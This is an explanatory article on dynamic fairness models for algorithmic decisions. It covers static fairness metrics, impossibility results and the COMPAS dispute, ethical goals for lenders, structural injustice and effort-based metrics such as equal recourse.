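# Dynamic Fairness Models: Joining Ethical Goals, Fairness Metrics and Effects over Time in Algorithmic Decisions

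## What a dynamic fairness model is

A dynamic fairness model is a way of judging a policy, meaning any rule that turns information about people into decisions about them, such as who gets a loan, a job or a training place. It combines an ethical goal stated in ordinary words, a metric that measures that goal, and a model of how the decisions later change people's situations. Schwöbel and Remmers proposed this combination for automated decision-making in *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022). Most earlier work measured fairness on one dataset at one time and did not address what happened afterwards to the decision subjects, the people the decisions are about.

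Tenure rules at American universities show why that omission matters. Assistant professors usually have about seven years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and caring for a child born in those years takes time away from research. Most research-intensive universities therefore give new parents extra time, typically a year, on the same terms for mothers and fathers. When such a policy starts, it passes a basic fairness test, because the rule doesn't depend on a parent's sex.

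*Equal but Inequitable* (Antecol, Bedard and Stearns, 2016) estimates how tenure rates changed within a university once it adopted the policy, using the careers of all assistant professors hired by the top 50 US economics departments between 1985 and 2004. Men's chance of tenure in their first job rose by 19 percentage points, while women's fell by 22. The policy doesn't require anyone to take time off, so a parent who can keep working gains a year of research and can submit to highly selective journals with less risk. Men published more in the five leading journals after the change, but women did not. Departments probably raised their standard for everyone as a result. However, the 2018 version in the *American Economic Review* also reports that neither sex became less likely to eventually earn tenure somewhere in the profession.

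### The static metrics

A static metric is a fairness measure computed on one set of data at one time. Write $G$ for a person's group, $X$ for the other information about them and $F$ for the decision, with $F=1$ for selection. The test that the tenure rule passes is *fairness through unawareness*, under which the decision-maker does not use the protected attribute (sex, race, religion and so on):

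$$F(X,G)=F(X)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call ignoring group membership ineffective, because other data often reveal the group anyway. An address can stand in for race. The tenure case shows a different weakness, since a rule that really was the same for everyone applied to people whose lives differed.

The other metrics look at who gets selected. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group 1, 40 are qualified, meaning here that they would repay; in group 2, 60 are. Let $Y=1$ stand for a qualified applicant. *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

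$$P(F=1\mid G=1)=P(F=1\mid G=2)$$

*Equal opportunity*, a metric that Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal selection rates among the qualified only:

$$P(F=1\mid Y=1,G=1)=P(F=1\mid Y=1,G=2)$$

*Equalised odds* is stricter. It adds the same condition for the unqualified, so that both kinds of error are equally common in the two groups:

$$P(F=1\mid Y=y,G=1)=P(F=1\mid Y=y,G=2)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

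If the lender somehow lends to every qualified applicant and no one else, it makes 40 loans in group 1 and 60 in group 2, so equal opportunity and equalised odds both hold. Demographic parity fails because the approval rates are 40% and 60%.

*Calibration* concerns a score $S$ rather than a decision. Applicants with the same score should repay equally often whichever group they come from:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,G=1)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,G=2)\quad\text{for every } s$$

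*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this definition. A stronger version requires the score to equal the actual frequency, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. The counterpart for yes-or-no decisions is *predictive parity*, which requires the same share of selected people to succeed in each group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity when the lender selects people above a threshold.

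*Individual fairness* makes no mention of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a distance $d(x,y)$ between any two people, small when they are alike for the task at hand, and require that their chances differ by no more than that:

$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities that person $x$ faces, and $D$ measures how far apart two such sets are. With the simplest choice of $D$, if two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. The limit for any two people therefore depends on $d$, which measures the distance between them. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose $d$ publicly, and they admit that justifying any particular choice is among the hardest parts of their scheme.

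The table compares four ways of lending to the same 200 people and shows that lending can be fair by one group metric and unfair by another. Each cell lists group 1's figure first.

| Lending rule | Loans | Qualified who get a loan | Unqualified who get a loan | Borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the qualified | 40 / 60 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 50 loans per group, qualified first | 50 / 50 | 100% / 83% | 17% / 0% | 80% / 100% |
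| Imperfect test, equal error rates | 45 / 55 | 75% / 75% | 25% / 25% | 67% / 82% |
| Imperfect test, equal repayment | 40 / 60 | 75% / 75% | 17% / 38% | 75% / 75% |

Only the second rule meets demographic parity, and it does so by refusing ten qualified people in group 2 while lending to ten in group 1 who will default. A lender can also meet parity with worse decisions. With good data on group 2 and none on group 1, it might choose 50 sound borrowers from group 2 and 50 people at random from group 1, of whom about 20 would repay. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it allows this, and because it rules out the perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in the share of people who are qualified.

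### The impossibility results

The last two rows of the table are a small version of a public quarrel. US courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was equally reliable for both races. Both statements were true, and Chouldechova showed why they could hardly fail to be. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members with $Y=1$; let PPV be the share of selected people who have $Y=1$; and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Then, by arithmetic alone,

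$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different $p$, their FPRs must differ. In the lending example, $p/(1-p)$ is 2/3 in group 1 and 3/2 in group 2, so the FPR is 2.25 times as high in group 2, as in the bottom row. In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

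*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the matching result for scores. It combines the stronger version of calibration with two balance conditions: qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. In the lending example, if qualified people average $u$ and unqualified people average $v$ in both groups, then $40u+60v=40$ and $60u+40v=60$, because calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to its number of qualified members. The only solution is $u=1$, $v=0$, which means the score is never wrong. The paper also shows that even coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

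Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict for a similar reason. Equalised odds requires the lender to select the same share $t$ of qualified applicants and the same share $f$ of unqualified applicants in both groups. Demographic parity then requires $0.4t+0.6f=0.6t+0.4f$, so $t=f$, and selection no longer depends on whether an applicant is qualified. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes more generally that when base rates are unequal, meeting both metrics amounts to random selection.

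Scholars disagree about how much these results bear on fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* records Green and Hu's complaint that calling a clash of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". It also reports Hedden's view that calibration within groups is the only one of the statistical criteria that fairness requires, in which case the theorems describe no moral conflict. Adding more metrics does not solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that whenever the data of two groups differ, a rule can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another, even at equal base rates. Many of these violations would trouble nobody, because almost any average that differs between the groups counts as a criterion, but passing a list of tests still does not guarantee that a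 rule is fair.

All these proofs assume that base rates are fixed. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, point out that researchers usually treat equal base rates as a rare exception because they assume the decision-maker cannot change them. Over years, it may be able to. An employer's hiring rule, for example, affects which workers find it worthwhile to acquire skills. In the labour-market models that Somerstep and colleagues study, an employer with enough freedom in how it treats each group can make the groups equally productive, after which the metrics no longer conflict. Real employers may not have nearly enough influence to do this, but the result suggests that a policy could try to change the 40 and the 60.

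### From static metrics to a dynamic model

Schwöbel and Remmers sort the static metrics by whether they concern the process of deciding or its results, a division loosely based on the philosopher John Rawls. They object that process criteria leave biased data as they are. A model that learns from past decisions learns the discrimination in them, even if the column for race is deleted. Some refined criteria block only the objectionable causal routes from the protected attribute to the decision, so that an employer may still require an engineering degree even though more men hold one. Schwöbel and Remmers find these criteria elegant where the causal data exist, but doubt that they often do, because one would have to model the whole history, including why few women chose engineering in the first place. That doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to their own proposal, because forecasting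 what a policy will do to people over ten years requires a causal model too, and that model is hardly easier to build.

Schwöbel and Remmers object that metrics of results overlook structural differences between groups. Equal opportunity and equalised odds treat unfairness as an uneven spread of errors. Like the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, Schwöbel and Remmers note that error-free decisions can also be unfair. A bank that lends only to the wealthy will be right nearly every time, but people from poorer families then never get the loans that could have helped them start a business and become good risks themselves. In the example, the lender that selects exactly the qualified applicants turns away 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2, yet scores perfectly on both metrics. It would score perfectly again next year even if it turned away just as many people in each group, or more.

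The difficulty in individual fairness is choosing the distance $d$. A designer who compares applicants only by their present qualifications treats the history of their groups as irrelevant. Schwöbel and Remmers follow Reuben Binns, who argues that individual and group fairness can agree if the distance accounts for ethically relevant differences, and that the supposed conflict between them comes mostly from unstated moral assumptions.

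Requiring demographic parity would sometimes break such patterns. In *Dynamic fairness*, Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019) built a model in which a perfectly accurate rule satisfies nearly every static metric, yet a slight initial gap grows until the protected group receives no positive decisions. Imposing parity in the same model closes the gap permanently. Schwöbel and Remmers are more cautious because a loan that someone cannot repay leaves them with a worse credit record than no loan. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the effects of positive decisions. In the model of Paaßen and colleagues, every positive decision improves the group's later scores, whereas in the lending model of Liu and colleagues, which Schwöbel and Remmers use as their computational example, a default lowers the borrower's score. A decision-maker cannot tell from the definition of parity which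 assumption holds in their case.

Schwöbel and Remmers draw two demands from this criticism. Decision-makers should state their ethical goals explicitly and independently of any formula. They should also judge an intervention by its effect on those goals, that is, by whether it improves the conditions that produced the unequal distribution. The three parts of a dynamic fairness model meet these demands, and each part can be challenged with its own question.

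We judge the *ethical goal* by whether we agree with it. Schwöbel and Remmers want the goal to be specific to the setting and to refer to who has been at a disadvantage there and why, so "equality" is too vague. Disagreement about the goal is philosophical, and they would involve ethicists and stakeholders in the debate. Universities that stopped the tenure clock had roughly the right kind of goal, which was to keep early parenthood from determining who gets a permanent post.

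The *formalisation* turns the goal into something measurable, and this step requires checking that the measure captures the goal. An existing metric is sometimes enough, but often a version that applies over years, or a different quantity such as a group's average qualification, is better. Schwöbel and Remmers borrow the test–retest reliability check from the social sciences, under which a measure is poor if it gives very different readings for two very similar situations. A reliable measure can still be the wrong one. The clock policy hurt women if one counts tenure in the first job, but not if one counts tenure anywhere in the profession. Which count to use depends on whether the universities cared about who staffs the top departments or about whose careers continue.

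The *model of downstream effects* describes how the decisions change people's later situation. A critic of this model asks whether the intervention has the claimed effect. Existing research and expert knowledge may answer that. Where they cannot, Schwöbel and Remmers suggest introducing the measure and observing what happens, within budget and ethical limits. For the tenure clock, the model would have had to describe what mothers and fathers do with an extra year and how departments respond to longer publication lists. Antecol and colleagues wrote a simple model of this kind, in which the added time changes where people dare to submit their papers, but by then the policies had long been in force. A university could have written one beforehand, though it might well have predicted the direction of the effect correctly and badly misjudged its size.

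Work on a later part can lead to changes in an earlier one. In Schwöbel and Remmers's main example, quotas for women on company boards, thinking about effects led them to choose a different goal.

They recommend the method to public institutions, governments and researchers, for decision processes that run over a long time and aim to change society. They think companies are less suited to it, because firms tend to plan over shorter periods and have other primary aims. They acknowledge that a model of downstream effects is difficult to build and needs data that follow people for years. Machine-learning researchers seldom have such data, and collecting them raises privacy problems. A ministry that plans over a long period faces the same difficulty, but it has more reason to pay for the data and perhaps more money to do so.

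### Dynamic fairness and long-term fairness

The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers use "temporal", "sequential", "non-static" and "dynamic" fairness as near-synonyms, and tried to organize them. In the survey's terminology, static fairness applies a predefined criterion and assumes that the environment stays constant. Long-term fairness covers every approach that considers more than a single moment. Dynamic fairness is one type of long-term fairness, concerned with how the system itself evolves.

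Gohar and colleagues distinguish four problem settings within long-term fairness. Most of the work belongs to dynamic modelling, which follows changing conditions over time, often through many rounds of decisions. Delayed impact covers consequences that appear only after a lag. In performative prediction, the predictions alter the outcomes they are meant to predict. Distribution shift is broader and covers any case in which the people a system is used on differ from those in its training data. A more recent paper, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), uses "long-term fairness" more narrowly, for settings in which decisions reshape the population they act on. It reports as a central finding that fairness in every round does not always produce fairness over the whole period, and can even harm the disadvantaged group.

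A dynamic fairness model in Schwöbel and Remmers's sense can take both its metric and its account of effects from several of these settings. It adds a written goal, which anyone can use to ask whether the mathematics is about the right thing. A good part of the literature in the survey concerns algorithms that learn as applicants arrive one after another and must never favour a less qualified applicant over a better one, but whose decisions do not change later applicants. Gohar and colleagues count such work as long-term fairness, but it cannot supply the third part of a dynamic fairness model, the account of downstream effects.

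## Stating the ethical goal

A dynamic fairness model starts with the goal because nobody can choose a metric, or decide which effects to forecast, without knowing what the decisions should achieve. A principle alone rarely settles that. For example, both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. As *Algorithmic Fairness* explains, the maxim could mean that defendants who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, which is roughly the standard behind ProPublica's complaint. It could also mean that defendants with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, which is the standard Northpointe used in its defence.

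More definite principles have the same problem. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), discuss the ideal that membership of a protected group should not affect a decision. Some researchers take this to mean that decisions must be statistically independent of group membership, while others take it to mean that membership must have no average causal effect on decisions. Suppose a lender's applicants from one group happen to be younger and so have shorter credit records. Approval rates then differ between groups, so the lender fails the statistical test, but it may pass the causal one if group membership didn't cause the shorter records.

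Schwöbel and Remmers therefore want goals that draw on local knowledge of racism, sexism, colonialism or class as well as on general principles. A lender still needs a principle, because history doesn't determine what would count as an improvement. The table lists six candidate principles.

| Principle | What it asks of a lender | What would show failure over the years |
|---|---|---|
| Formal equality | Apply the same criteria to everyone | Applicants with the same record keep getting different answers |
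| Fair equality of opportunity (Rawls) | Help people with the same talent and willingness to have the same chance of becoming creditworthy | Equally able and willing people from one group still qualify less often |
| Priority to the worst-off | Give more weight to gains and losses for the poorest | The poorest applicants end up worse off than under another feasible policy |
| Luck egalitarianism | Offset disadvantages that people did not choose, but not the results of their choices | Family background still predicts credit among people who made similar choices |
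| Relational equality | Deal with applicants as social equals | One group still borrows on degrading terms or from separate lenders, even if it borrows as much |
| Repair of past wrongs | Make good the losses that earlier wrongs caused, above all the lender's own | The wronged families' losses remain when the programme ends |

Formal equality is the easiest of these to check, but a lender can satisfy it for decades while the gap between groups grows. Green (2021), in *Impossibility of What?*, argues that the formal approach, which dominates research on algorithmic fairness, is poorly suited to pursuing equality. Sharad Goel takes nearly the opposite view in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. He thinks it is often better to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate risk estimates, because parity rules can harm the groups they are supposed to protect.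 He also warns that a careless choice of what to predict can reproduce old biases in the estimates.

Rawls's principle concerns what happens before anyone applies. It requires that people with the same talent and willingness have equal chances of meeting the criteria. A lender has only a little control over those chances, for example by offering first loans that let people build a credit record. Talent and willingness are also hard to observe, and school results are a poor substitute because unequal schooling may be part of the problem.

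Luck egalitarians face a similar difficulty in separating luck from effort. Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (2021), add that an organisation correcting for bad luck people had earlier in life must also know what other institutions are doing about it. Otherwise several institutions might compensate for the same disadvantage while none addresses another.

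Giving priority to the worst-off, at least in its simplest form, avoids the question of how much effort people made. However, it has no special connection with race or sex, and it may not even favour making loans easier to get. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, points out that an employer might help the worst-off more by keeping its hiring criteria and giving them the money that changing the criteria would have cost, because they seldom come close to being hired. The same could be true of a bank whose poorest applicants are far below its threshold.

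*Reparative Justice* (2018) describes repair as shifting the burden of a wrongful harm from the victims to those who caused it or were complicit. Those people must bear some fault, but need not be fully morally culpable. A bank that refused loans to a district for decades therefore owes more than a competitor that opened last year.

The newcomer may still have a weaker duty. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that an institution has a moral reason not to compound an injustice. An institution compounds an injustice when it bases a decision on the wrong or its direct effects and so makes the victim worse off. In her example, employers have discriminated against Darnell, a black applicant for a home loan, so his salary is low. The lender considers credit history, health and marital status instead of salary, but discrimination may have damaged all of these too. Hellman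 accepts that other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound injustice, and that this reason might help only people who fall just short of the lender's standard.

### Accurate decisions and patterned inequality

Eidelson argues that a lender's decisions could be unjust even if it could foresee exactly who would repay. The first of the argument's two steps is that inequality does extra damage when it follows race, gender or another socially important identity. Employers and lenders who notice the pattern use the visible trait as a shortcut for judging individuals. People who expect this have less reason to acquire skills, which confirms the stereotype. Where neighbourhoods and social networks are segregated, one person's losses also reduce the chances of others around them. Stigma then makes the wider society slower to help, which Eidelson illustrates by contrasting the American response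 to crack cocaine in black communities with the response to opioids in white ones. A society with just as much inequality but without this pattern could avoid these particular harms.

Second, accurate selection keeps the pattern going, because people who have had fewer opportunities will on average be less qualified. In the earlier lending example, perfect foresight produces 40 loans in group 1 and 60 in group 2, and the extra loans give group 2 more businesses and homes to pass on. Real predictions tend to make this worse, because able people from a disadvantaged group usually have less in common with other top performers. Their success is therefore harder to predict, and a lender looking for the safest borrowers will miss more of them.

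Eidelson's objection would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently, but it does depend on what a different policy would achieve. If a bank relaxed its mortgage criteria and many of the new borrowers then lost their homes, the pattern might get worse. In that case Eidelson would keep the stricter criteria, even though they produce a larger racial gap in lending, and Goel could agree. Much of their dispute is therefore about what happens to the extra borrowers, which a lender can investigate.

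Hellman objects that this leaves out the individual. On her view, Darnell has a complaint of his own, regardless of how his loan would affect the larger pattern. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Hellman treats the illegitimate origin of a disadvantage as central, while Eidelson treats a severe enough pattern as sufficient. Eidelson answers Hellman with the example of a prisoner who fails a personality test for early release because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. The state would have reason to use such a test even in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson thinks it owes this prisoner only what it owes to others who are as badly off and as dangerous. He also mentions minimum heights for prison guards, which exclude many women although no past wrong made women shorter. Patterned inequality, unlike compounding injustice, explains what is troubling about that rule.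 Hellman has replied that their intuitions may simply differ. The choice between their views matters to a lender when, for instance, an applicant from the better-off group is poor because of a crime against her. Hellman's principle gives the lender a reason to make allowances for her, but Eidelson's argument from patterns does not.

Eidelson concedes that other people may be just as badly off as those his argument protects but get no help, because helping them would not change the pattern. A lender that finds this hard to defend could adopt a second aim of giving priority to the worst-off.

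In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen raises a different problem, which applies to any definition of fairness as parity. A decision-maker can remove a gap by making one group worse off and helping nobody. For example, the lender with perfect foresight could refuse 20 sound applicants in group 2 so that each group receives 40 loans. Thomsen concludes that indirect discrimination is bad because of the harm it causes. Eidelson's argument partly avoids this objection because it also rests on harm, but the goal of only closing the gap does not.

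### End state, procedure or path

An ethical goal can describe how a lender should decide, the result it wants, or the whole course of events between the two. Most fairness metrics describe a result. Researchers pick an ideal state, express it as a metric and adjust the algorithm until past data satisfy it. Fazelpour and colleagues object that this works only if future applicants resemble past ones, and that the policy itself can change who applies and how they behave.

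They cite an experiment with computer science admissions data in which a seemingly reasonable target hurt women in the subfields where they were scarcest. Algorithms had to select men and women at equal rates without using anyone's sex as an input, so they relied on stand-ins such as the applicant's subfield. The algorithms favoured applicants in human–computer interaction, where women were already better represented, and marked down applicants to male-dominated subfields, including the women. Applicants also gained a reason to misreport their subfield, and if enough did so, the method would no longer produce parity.

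Fazelpour and colleagues also point out that two societies with identical statistics may need opposite policies because their people would respond differently. A target state does not help distinguish the two societies. It also suggests that the work ends once the target is reached, although societies keep changing. Fazelpour and Lipton would therefore start from the complaints of people affected by decisions, and treat an ideal as a hypothesis about how to remedy those complaints, to be revised if it fails. This approach also includes complaints that comparisons between groups miss. A judge who denies parole to everyone treats all groups equally but still wrongs the defendants, and a lender that charges everyone ruinous interest likewise wrongs its borrowers.

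The political theorist Jon Elster draws a more radical conclusion from the same uncertainty. Fazelpour and colleagues report that Elster thinks institutions cannot reliably foresee how people will respond to a policy, and should therefore judge the procedure. A good procedure removes known obstacles to good decisions, such as prejudice and errors of reasoning, and then one should "let the chips fall where they may". A lender following this advice might hide applicants' names from loan officers, correct mistakes in credit files and hear appeals. It could check all of this now, but it may wait decades to learn whether a mortgage will default, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

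Elster also warns that someone who wants a policy for selfish or ideological reasons can search for a causal model that supports it. Dynamic fairness modelling is open to this abuse.

Fazelpour and colleagues reply that Elster himself lets institutions overturn bad results, which requires judging results, although this takes less detailed knowledge than planning for every effect in advance. They add that calling a bias an obstacle already assumes some standard for good decisions. Their reply, like the tenure clock example, shows that procedure can't be the whole goal, but it doesn't remove the danger of convenient models. A lender can reduce that danger by writing down what would count as failure before it sees any forecast.

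Their own proposal is to judge the whole path, and they suggest three ways of doing so.

*Course over time.* Suppose approval rates for two groups differ by 20 percentage points. Plan A keeps the gap at 20 for two years and then holds it at 10. Plan B keeps it at 20 for eight years and then holds it at 2. If we add up the yearly gaps, A is better over any period shorter than 15.5 years and B over any longer one. If we judge only the end state, B is better, but this leaves out the people the lender turns away during the first eight years. Whether it is acceptable to disadvantage them for the sake of later applicants has to be decided when choosing a policy. Fazelpour and colleagues argue that adding up the gaps is not enough, because a decision-maker can change course and may accept some harm now in order to learn, as doctors do in clinical trials. For example, the lender might approve a few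 applicants just below its threshold to find out how many repay.

*Robustness.* Fazelpour and colleagues prefer policies that work under a wide range of conditions, even if the best possible result is less good. In a simulated job market they describe, only some employers followed a version of demographic parity. The benefit to the disadvantaged group fell quickly as more employers ignored the rule, so the group got less than half the benefit when half the employers complied. Other versions of the rule were more robust but sorted disadvantaged workers into the complying firms and everyone else into the rest. A relational egalitarian would count that segregation as a failure even if total hiring became equal. A lender should likewise ask whether its plan still helps if rival banks do nothing.

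However, planning for other people's bad behaviour is awkward. Fazelpour and colleagues imagine a well-qualified minority candidate for a job serving racist customers. An algorithm that ignores the customers' racism may mispredict how the job will go, but lowering her score because of it would accommodate the racism.

*Representation.* Every model of a path leaves things out, and the choice of what to leave out affects the moral verdict. If a lender models only credit scores, a borrower who skips meals to keep up her repayments looks like a success, but she may not if the model includes household spending. The right level of detail depends partly on the lender's aim. A lender that wants only to avoid further harm can model less of the past than one that wants to repair harm already done.

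### Structural injustice and who sets the goal

Kasirzadeh (2022) argues in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* that most fairness research leaves out structural injustice. In her example, a technology company has driven up housing costs in a city. Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two, faces eviction because her landlord wants to renovate and charge more. She applies for a bank loan, and an algorithm that satisfies an equal-opportunity metric grants her the maximum amount. The company boasts of its social justice. But Mandy's wage is the same and she still can't afford the rents, so she will probably sink into debt.

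Kasirzadeh draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who called an injustice structural when social processes threaten large groups with domination or deprive them of the means to develop their abilities, while giving other people more opportunities. Most people involved may be following accepted rules. Distributing loans differently would leave these processes in place. Young held that everyone who takes part in them has some responsibility for changing them. How much responsibility each person has depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act together with others.

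The example is a strong argument against a goal that mentions only who gets loans. It doesn't show that fair lending is unimportant, since the same loan might have helped Mandy in a city with stable rents. A model of downstream effects could have predicted her debt if it had included rents. But no lending rule could have lowered the rents, and few lenders have as much influence over a city as the company in Kasirzadeh's example. She also leaves open how to weigh structural demands against distributive ones. An ordinary lender can at least say which causes it can't control and whom it will press to deal with them.

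This affects who should take part in setting the goal. Fazelpour and colleagues want a range of perspectives, partly because participants know about causes as well as values. A tenant could have told the company what would happen to Mandy's loan. Young's point about collective ability suggests inviting bodies that can already organise people, such as unions and faith groups. A lender should also hear from applicants it refused and borrowers who defaulted. They are harder to reach than its current customers but know more about how its policies fail.

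### A goal statement for a lender

A vague goal might read: "Our bank is committed to fair lending and equal opportunity for all our customers." A bank could approve 40 applicants from one group and 60 from the other for ever without contradicting this, or cut both to 40. The word "customers" even leaves out the people it turns away. Here is a repaired version for an imaginary bank:

> We lend to small businesses across the city. About 40 in 100 applicants from the eastern districts could repay a loan, compared with 60 in 100 elsewhere. One reason is that banks, including ours, refused to lend there until the 1990s, so families have less property to offer as security. We want people in these districts to have the same chance of becoming creditworthy as equally able and willing people elsewhere. We aim to halve the gap within ten years by offering small first loans and by counting a record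 of paying rent on time. We will not narrow the gap by refusing sound applicants from other districts, or by making loans that we expect to leave borrowers poorer. We will regard the policy as failing if the gap is no smaller after five years, if it shrinks only because other districts decline, or if more borrowers in the eastern districts lose homes or savings because of our loans. We do not control rents, but we will tell the city council how they affect our borrowers. Residents, including people we have refused, helped to write this goal and will review it with us every two years.

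People can disagree with specific parts of this statement. A defender of formal equality will reject the special first loans, and a historian may dispute how much of the gap the old refusals explain. Hellman would question the use of rent records, because discrimination can also affect who manages to pay the rent on time. The bank must also still decide how to measure creditworthiness.

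## Choosing a metric that covers time

The imaginary bank needs a metric to tell whether it is meeting its goal of "the same chance of becoming creditworthy". It could compare groups or compare similar individuals, and researchers often treat these as rival kinds of fairness. If the bank approves more applicants from the eastern districts to equalise approval rates, it may refuse a man from elsewhere whose record is just as good, and he can complain that it treated similar cases differently.

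Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that this conflict comes from unstated moral and factual assumptions, and he uses a lending example to show that it disappears once a bank states them. The bank's records show women repaying less reliably than men. The bank learns that clerks gave men more leeway on deadlines, and that more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it considers these causes unjust, it can equalise approval rates, which is a group metric, or compare individuals after adjusting the women's records for the disadvantage. Either way, some men will lose loans to women with weaker raw records. If the bank instead attributes the difference to choices people are responsible for, it can compare raw records or require calibration, neither of which closes the gap in approvals. The bank therefore has to settle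 why the records differ, and it can then find a suitable individual or group metric.

Binns describes two ends of a range, and most lenders will be somewhere between them. The bank's goal statement lists its past refusals as one cause of the 20-point gap in creditworthiness, so the bank must estimate how much of the gap to correct for.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) agree that the dispute is about values, not mathematics, but they still regard individual and group fairness as conflicting, because group comparisons leave out harm to particular people. An average adjustment has this defect, since extra points for every eastern applicant also help the well-off ones and do nothing for a poor applicant from another district. Binns points out that individual fairness has a similar defect, because it treats everyone with the same recorded features alike, whatever else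 is true of them. A group metric is the natural choice for a goal about districts, though the bank will still need a way to hear unusual cases.

### Whether the number measures the goal

Jacobs and Wallach use the same reliability check as Schwöbel and Remmers, and give examples of measures that fail it. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness in one year and 96 in the next, a change that reflects the scoring more than his teaching. The choice of period can also cause such errors. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

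The test is harder to apply over ten years, because the bank hopes its measure will change. To allow for this, the bank can keep a fixed sample of old files and score them again each year. Any change in those scores comes from the formula rather than the applicants.

A metric has *validity* if it measures the right thing. Some American health systems used predicted costs to find the patients with the greatest needs and offer them extra care. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients. Only 18% of the patients selected by one of these cost models were Black.

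Models of lending over time sometimes use a credit score as a stand-in for well-being, and it has a similar weakness. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a milder case, the use of income to measure social and economic status, which makes a rich artist who earns little look poor. A credit score leaves out more than income does, because it summarises how someone has handled debt. It does not cover savings, rent or health, and a comfortable family that never borrows may hardly have a score. A borrower's score can also improve over a year in which their life gets worse, for example because they took a second job to avoid default.

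The bank could accept this error if it were the same everywhere. But eastern families have less property to fall back on, so the same score may go with more hardship there, just as the same medical cost went with more illness among Black patients. The bank could check by asking borrowers with equal scores about their savings and unpaid bills. The score may be good enough for the bank's aim of equal creditworthiness, but the bank needs a different measure to keep its promise not to make loans that it expects to leave borrowers poorer.

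### Metrics based on effort

A static metric records who gets a loan today. Effort-based metrics also consider what refused applicants would have to do to get one later. Let $e(x,x')$ be the effort of changing one's record from $x$ to $x'$, and let $r(x)$ be the least effort that would turn a refusal into an approval:

$$r(x)=\min_{x':\,F(x')=1} e(x,x')$$

*Equal recourse*, which Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, proposed, requires the average of this effort to be the same for refused people in both groups:

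$$E[r(X)\mid F=0,G=1]=E[r(X)\mid F=0,G=2]$$

The principle behind it is agency. Gupta and colleagues hold that people should be able to act to reverse a bad decision. They object to a lender that offers one group a cheap course in money management but tells another to double its net worth.

*Equal improvability* sets a limit $\delta$ on effort and compares the shares of refused people who could qualify within it:

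$$P(r(X)\le\delta\mid F=0,G=1)=P(r(X)\le\delta\mid F=0,G=2)$$

Guldogan and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, want rejected people to have equally good prospects whatever their group, and so equal reason to try to improve. They count only changes that affect whether someone is qualified, such as earning a higher salary, which excludes changing marital status to get a better decision from the algorithm.

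*Bounded effort* is an earlier idea. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, compare the average gain that members of each group could make with effort of at most $\delta$. If $b(x)$ is the benefit that someone with record $x$ receives, the quantity to equalise is

$$E\Big[\max_{x':\,e_g(X,x')\le\delta}\big(b(x')-b(X)\big)\,\Big|\,G=g\Big]$$

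For yes-or-no decisions, Guldogan and colleagues measure this by counting the people who are refused now but could qualify within $\delta$ and dividing by the size of the whole group, including those already approved.

Suppose the bank refuses 60 of 100 eastern applicants and 40 of 100 from elsewhere, and measures effort in months of saving. In both groups, a quarter of the refused applicants need 4 months and the rest need 20. With a six-month limit, equal improvability holds because 25% of the refused applicants in each group can qualify in time. Equal recourse also holds, because the average is 16 months in both groups. Bounded effort in its yes-or-no form fails, because the refused applicants who can qualify in time make up 15% of all eastern applicants and 10% of those from elsewhere. The eastern figure is higher only because the bank refused more people there. If one of the 40 refused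 applicants from elsewhere needed 180 months instead of 20, that single person would raise the group's average to 20 months and make equal recourse fail, while equal improvability would still hold.

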